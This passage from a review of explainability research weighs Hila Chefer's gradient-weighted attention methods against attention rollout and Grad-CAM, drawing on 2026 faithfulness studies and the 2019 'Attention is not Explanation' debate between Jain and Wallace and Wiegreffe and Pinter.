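On a Vision Transformer, inpainting scored 0.57, about level with blurring and with mean colour, which scored 0.54. Cohen and colleagues conclude that this model is less sensitive to unnatural images than the older networks. That is partly reassuring about the 2021 results, which came from the same kind of model. But deletion, the alteration most like the masking Chefer used, scored only 0.19. The comparison also assumes that every real method should score well away from random. The methods included raw attention and rollout, and a metric that correctly gave a poor method a near-random score would look worse by this measure.

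Cohen and colleagues then asked 22 people to choose between pairs of maps where inpainting and a usual test favoured different methods. Across 656 responses, they overwhelmingly preferred the map that inpainting favoured, and mostly agreed with one another. This supports only the maps' plausibility, because the participants could see the picture and the prediction but not what the classifier had used. Cohen and colleagues take it as evidence of faithfulness too.

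Liu and colleagues proposed a different kind of check in 2022, the faithfulness violation test, which examines whether deleting the supposedly relevant pixels lowers the model's confidence in its answer. It bears on Chefer's complaint about rollout because deleting a patch that counts against the answer should raise confidence. But when Cohen and colleagues tried the test on common explanation methods, it failed to distinguish them from random maps. They suspect it has the same weakness as the other deletion tests.

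### Tests by other groups

Three studies from 2026 tested rollout against gradient-based methods, but none included transformer attribution or GAE by name. Their results for rollout differ widely.

The most favourable result comes from Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained a small Vision Transformer to recognise defect patterns on silicon wafers, then set the pixels each method ranked highest to zero and tracked the model's confidence. Lower scores are better. Rollout scored 0.221, while Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no better than a random order at 0.480. Over three training runs, rollout averaged 0.211 and last-layer attention 0.367, so combining attention across layers helped.

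Jia and colleagues propose that explanations tend to be more faithful when they are based directly on the operations a model uses to route information, such as attention. Their wafer results show that attention weights can identify important pixels without gradients, and that using gradients doesn't guarantee a good map. The results are weaker evidence against Chefer's methods, which apply gradients in every layer, because Grad-CAM used them in only one layer here.

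Rollout's advantage also depended on the set-up. When Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's score rose to 0.693, and a convolutional network with Grad-CAM did best. On a second data set, with photographs of defective products, rollout on a Vision Transformer scored 0.770, worse than Grad-CAM on each of three other models. Jia and colleagues did not run Grad-CAM on the Vision Transformer there, so the new ranking may reflect the models as much as the methods. In the same experiment, rollout's maps overlapped most with the marked defects but did worst on deletion, so a good segmentation score doesn't establish that a map is faithful.

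Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16 and found rollout the most stable. Small changes to the picture altered its maps by 0.090 on their scale, against 0.186 for the next best method. But rollout's maps were nearly flat, so they had little room to change. Their highest point fell inside the box around the object in 64% of pictures, barely more than the 61% for a random point. AttnLRP reached 83% and Grad-CAM 93%.

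Grad-CAM did well here but poorly in 2021 and on the wafers. Nishankar and colleagues applied it to the patch vectors entering the last layer, while Chefer and colleagues had applied it to attention weights, which may partly explain its low scores in 2021. The study is less informative about faithfulness, because one of its two faithfulness measures could not distinguish between the methods and the other was inconclusive.

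*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, by Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), has the comparison closest to Chefer's argument. They tested explanations of a transformer's predictions as it classified breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. One method they tested, gradient attention rollout, adds class gradients to rollout, the same general idea as GAE. They removed patches by blocking attention to them, so the model never received artificial pixels. Gradient attention rollout scored 0.336, plain rollout 0.413 and a random order 0.512, where lower is better.

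Poolpol and colleagues then made the gradient maps class-agnostic by using the absolute values of the gradients and averaging the maps over the three diagnoses. The score rose to 0.409, almost the same as plain rollout's. They infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from having information about the class rather than from better tracing of content through the model. This fits Chefer's view that attention lacks class information. It also suggests that gradients add little when the question isn't about a particular class.

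The result depends on how Poolpol and colleagues removed the patches. When they painted patches black instead, gradient attention rollout scored 0.346 and a random order scored 0.355, too close to tell apart. The classifier was also right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, and they caution that the ranking may differ for stronger models.

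## Where does her position stand in the "Attention is not Explanation" debate?

The debate began in 2019, two years before Chefer's first papers on the subject, and concerned simpler models than those she studies. The critics of attention argued that attention weights differ from other measures of importance, and that very different weights can give the same prediction. Chefer argues that the weights leave out most of the computation and cannot distinguish one class from another. The best-known defence of attention answers the critics' second argument but largely does not address hers.

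### The case against attention in 2019

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly tested BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer gives each vector a weight, and the classifier receives only the weighted sum. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about news articles.

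If attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with two others, the gradient of the output with respect to each input word and leave-one-out, which is the change in the output when that word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. On long film reviews, attention and gradients had an average τ of 0.37, so they agreed on just over two thirds of the pairs. Across all tasks, the averages ran from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out.

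Unimportant words could lower these figures by adding noise to the rankings. But gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, so noise is unlikely to be the only cause. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM is another cause, because each of its vectors may contain information from any word in the text. When they used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the averages for gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout to address the same kind of mixing in transformers.

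The second argument is that the weights are not unique. In one negative film review, the model's attention highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same output, 0.01 on a scale where 0 is negative. Even shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For each text, they then looked for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output almost the same, within 0.01 for classification. These weights were often almost as different from the originals as possible. The records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in those records probably settle the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

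Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights from similar classifiers and counted how many removals it took to change the decision. Removing the highest weights first often took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking the weights by their gradients often took far fewer still. In every model that combined information from different words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

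Serrano and Smith also ranked items by the attention weight multiplied by its gradient, which often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient alone. GAE later used the same product, though with the gradient of a logit rather than a probability. This ranking is the closest the 2019 papers come to supporting Chefer's method. But the gradient estimates the effect of a small change in an attention weight, so we would expect it to predict well what happens when that weight is removed. Serrano and Smith also warn that multi-head attention and self-attention, which transformers use, may behave differently.

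### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the correlation results convincing but challenge the argument about uniqueness. They object that Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately for each text, without changing the part of the model that computes them. This doesn't show that any trained model would produce such weights. They also argue that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". Film reviews in the data average 179 words and the output is a single number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights lead to the same result.

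They proposed four tests of whether attention is informative in a given model:

1. Replace the learned weights with equal ones, to see whether the model needs attention at all.
2. Retrain the model from several random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
3. Give the weights to a simpler model that handles each word separately, to see whether they help it.
4. Train a second model, an adversary, to make the same predictions with attention weights as different as possible.

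The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. Higher scores are better.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent model, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
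| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, recurrent model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On two further news-sorting tasks, equal weights lowered performance by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks because attention cannot explain much in a model whose performance barely depends on it. After retraining, the weights stayed similar on short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so finding very different weights for those patients means little.

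The adversary partly confirmed Jain and Wallace's claim. On long film reviews, it kept an F1 score of 0.906 even though its weights differed from the originals by an average distance of 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. But Jain and Wallace's search exaggerated how freely the weights can change, because it found much larger distances for similar changes in the output. The original weights also helped the simple model on all four tasks, while the adversary's weights were poor guides on three of them.

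The guide test shows that attention weights contain useful information about which words matter for a task, but it is weaker evidence that they explain the model they came from. A list of emotional words would help almost any classifier of film reviews, whether or not the original model relied on those words.

### Does the reply answer Chefer?

Chefer's objection that the attention map is the same for every class would hold even if the weights were unique. If only one set of weights could produce the answer "dog", the map would still be the same for "cat". Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of multiple explanations doesn't address this objection.

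The two sides disagree less about what attention leaves out than their papers' titles suggest. Chefer and her co-authors wrote that attention reflects one aspect of the network, and Wiegreffe and Pinter regard it as a partial view of how a model works. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether this counts as an explanation depends on whether someone wants a plausible account or a faithful one. Chefer and her co-authors stay out of that dispute, writing that their approach "avoids controversial issues" and aims to do better on the field's accepted benchmarks.

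One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections applies to Chefer's method. They criticise Jain and Wallace for treating attention weights as independent of the rest of the model. Chefer's gradients also treat them this way, because they measure the effect of changing one weight at a time, but only for tiny changes around the weights the model computed.

Experimental results are hard to transfer between this debate and Chefer's work. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only recurrent models with one attention layer, while Chefer is concerned with transformers that have many. The task also matters. In one comparison in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, also from 2019, learned attention made little difference to text classification, which casts doubt on whether conclusions from such classifiers extend to tasks like translation.

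Jain and Wallace's correlations are not evidence for Chefer's maps either. The correlations measure how well attention agrees with gradients, and her maps are computed partly from gradients, so they could agree better without being more faithful. Jain and Wallace also use a different gradient from hers. They take it with respect to the input words and hold the attention weights fixed, while she takes it with respect to the attention weights. Jain and Wallace also warn against treating gradients as ground truth. Tests that remove parts of the input, such as Chefer's perturbation tests, give more independent evidence, though they have their own weaknesses.

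### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to find the most relevant words when saliency methods, such as gradients, LRP and word removal, exist for that purpose. They assume the user is a developer, who needs a faithful explanation more than a convincing one. Attention describes one point in the computation, while saliency methods typically cover the whole path from the input words to the output. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, since a developer can compute the gradient with one line of code. They also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients instead of using the gradients directly.

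This argument supports Chefer's rejection of raw attention, but it also raises the question of why her own methods don't calculate the relevance of the input directly. Transformer attribution and GAE still combine attention layers much as rollout does. Chefer and colleagues answer that several gradient methods that do calculate input relevance directly give similar maps whichever class they explain. They present this as an observation, however, and leave those methods out of their main comparisons. The LRP method in a 2025 paper Chefer co-wrote does trace relevance to the input, so it fits Bastings and Filippova's recommendation better.

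Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, approach the question mathematically. They study a classifier with one attention layer, whose output is linear in the value vectors: w · (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …), averaged over several heads. They derive formulas for two other kinds of explanation. One uses gradients with respect to the input words. The other is LIME, which hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts, the LIME score of word t is approximately

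3/2 × average over heads of w · (aₜvₜ − aₕvₕ)

where aₜ and vₜ are the word's attention weight and value vector, w holds the final layer's weights, and h stands for the "unknown word" marker put in the word's place. LIME thus compares what the word contributes with what its replacement would contribute. The word's own contribution, unlike its attention weight, can be zero or negative.

The term aₜ(w · vₜ) also appears when Lopardo and colleagues multiply the gradient by the input. In this model, GAE computes the same term, apart from a constant factor, before it discards negative values. The match supports GAE's use of this term. The formulas don't show that GAE's way of combining layers is right, because the model has a single layer, with no skip connections or feed-forward networks. Lopardo and colleagues note that errors in the approximation could build up in deeper models. They conclude,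 like Bastings and Filippova, that gradient and perturbation methods can reveal more than attention weights.

### How her work entered the debate

Neither of Chefer's 2021 papers cites Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, or Wiegreffe and Pinter, though the first uses ERASER, a benchmark that Jain and Wallace helped create, for its test on film reviews. In the second, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer and her co-authors complain that research on explaining transformers "overly focuses on pure attention maps". They discuss rollout and earlier relevance methods as predecessors to their work.

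The link to the debate came later, when Bakish and colleagues, including Chefer, presented her first method in a 2025 paper as an answer to the problems that Jain and Wallace had found. They also wrote that Jain and Wallace published "later" than Abnar and Zuidema, but *Attention is not Explanation* appeared in 2019 and Abnar and Zuidema's rollout in 2020.

Other researchers disagree on where to place her. Lopardo and colleagues cite her first 2021 paper as an example of using attention weights as explanations, even though she argues there against using them alone. The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) more accurately describes GAE as a class-dependent method that extends attention-based interpretation to models with several kinds of input, and it mentions the use of gradients to average the heads. Bakish and colleagues call transformer attribution a hybrid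 of LRP and attention maps. GAE in particular is easy to classify as an attention method because it keeps the attention weights and changes how much each one counts.

### Using attention after rejecting it

Chefer has continued to teach attention as a tool for explanation. In June 2023 she and Sayak Paul of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave the tutorial *All Things ViTs* at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. They wrote in its introduction that "attention can be used to explain the predictions" of a model, and they titled one part of the outline "Using attention as an explanation". "Attention" here probably includes attention weighted by gradients, since the first item on the reading list is her paper on GAE, though the wording resembles the view she had criticised. In their abstract, Chefer and Paul say that researchers need tools to understand attention so that they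 can use it more responsibly.

Her work on image generation departs further from the 2021 papers because it uses attention maps without weighting them by gradients. Models such as Stable Diffusion turn random noise into a picture step by step, following a written prompt. In their cross-attention layers, each region of the picture uses information from the words of the prompt, so every word has a map of the regions that attend to it. These models sometimes leave out something the prompt asks for, such as the dog in "a cat and a dog".

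*Attend-and-Excite* (2023), which Chefer co-wrote, offers a remedy based on these maps. The method treats high attention to "dog" in a region as a sign that a dog is taking shape there. At each of the earlier steps, it finds the requested object whose strongest attention weight is lowest and adjusts the unfinished picture to raise that weight, which makes the object more likely to appear. It uses gradients only to work out how to adjust the picture.

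*Attend-and-Excite*'s use of cross-attention doesn't contradict Chefer's objection about classes. A classifier's raw attention gives one map for all possible answers, whereas cross-attention gives separate maps for "cat" and "dog". Its task is also different, since it has to locate where a word is affecting the picture, not explain why a classifier chose one answer over another. Users can check whether the dog appears in the result.

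Her objections about value vectors and the equal weighting of heads still apply. The method's success suggests that such maps can be useful anyway, but it isn't clean evidence that attention causes the object to appear, because adjusting the unfinished picture changes much else in the model besides the attention weights. Bastings and Filippova report a similar argument from Grimsley and colleagues that no one can change attention in a deep network while keeping everything else fixed.
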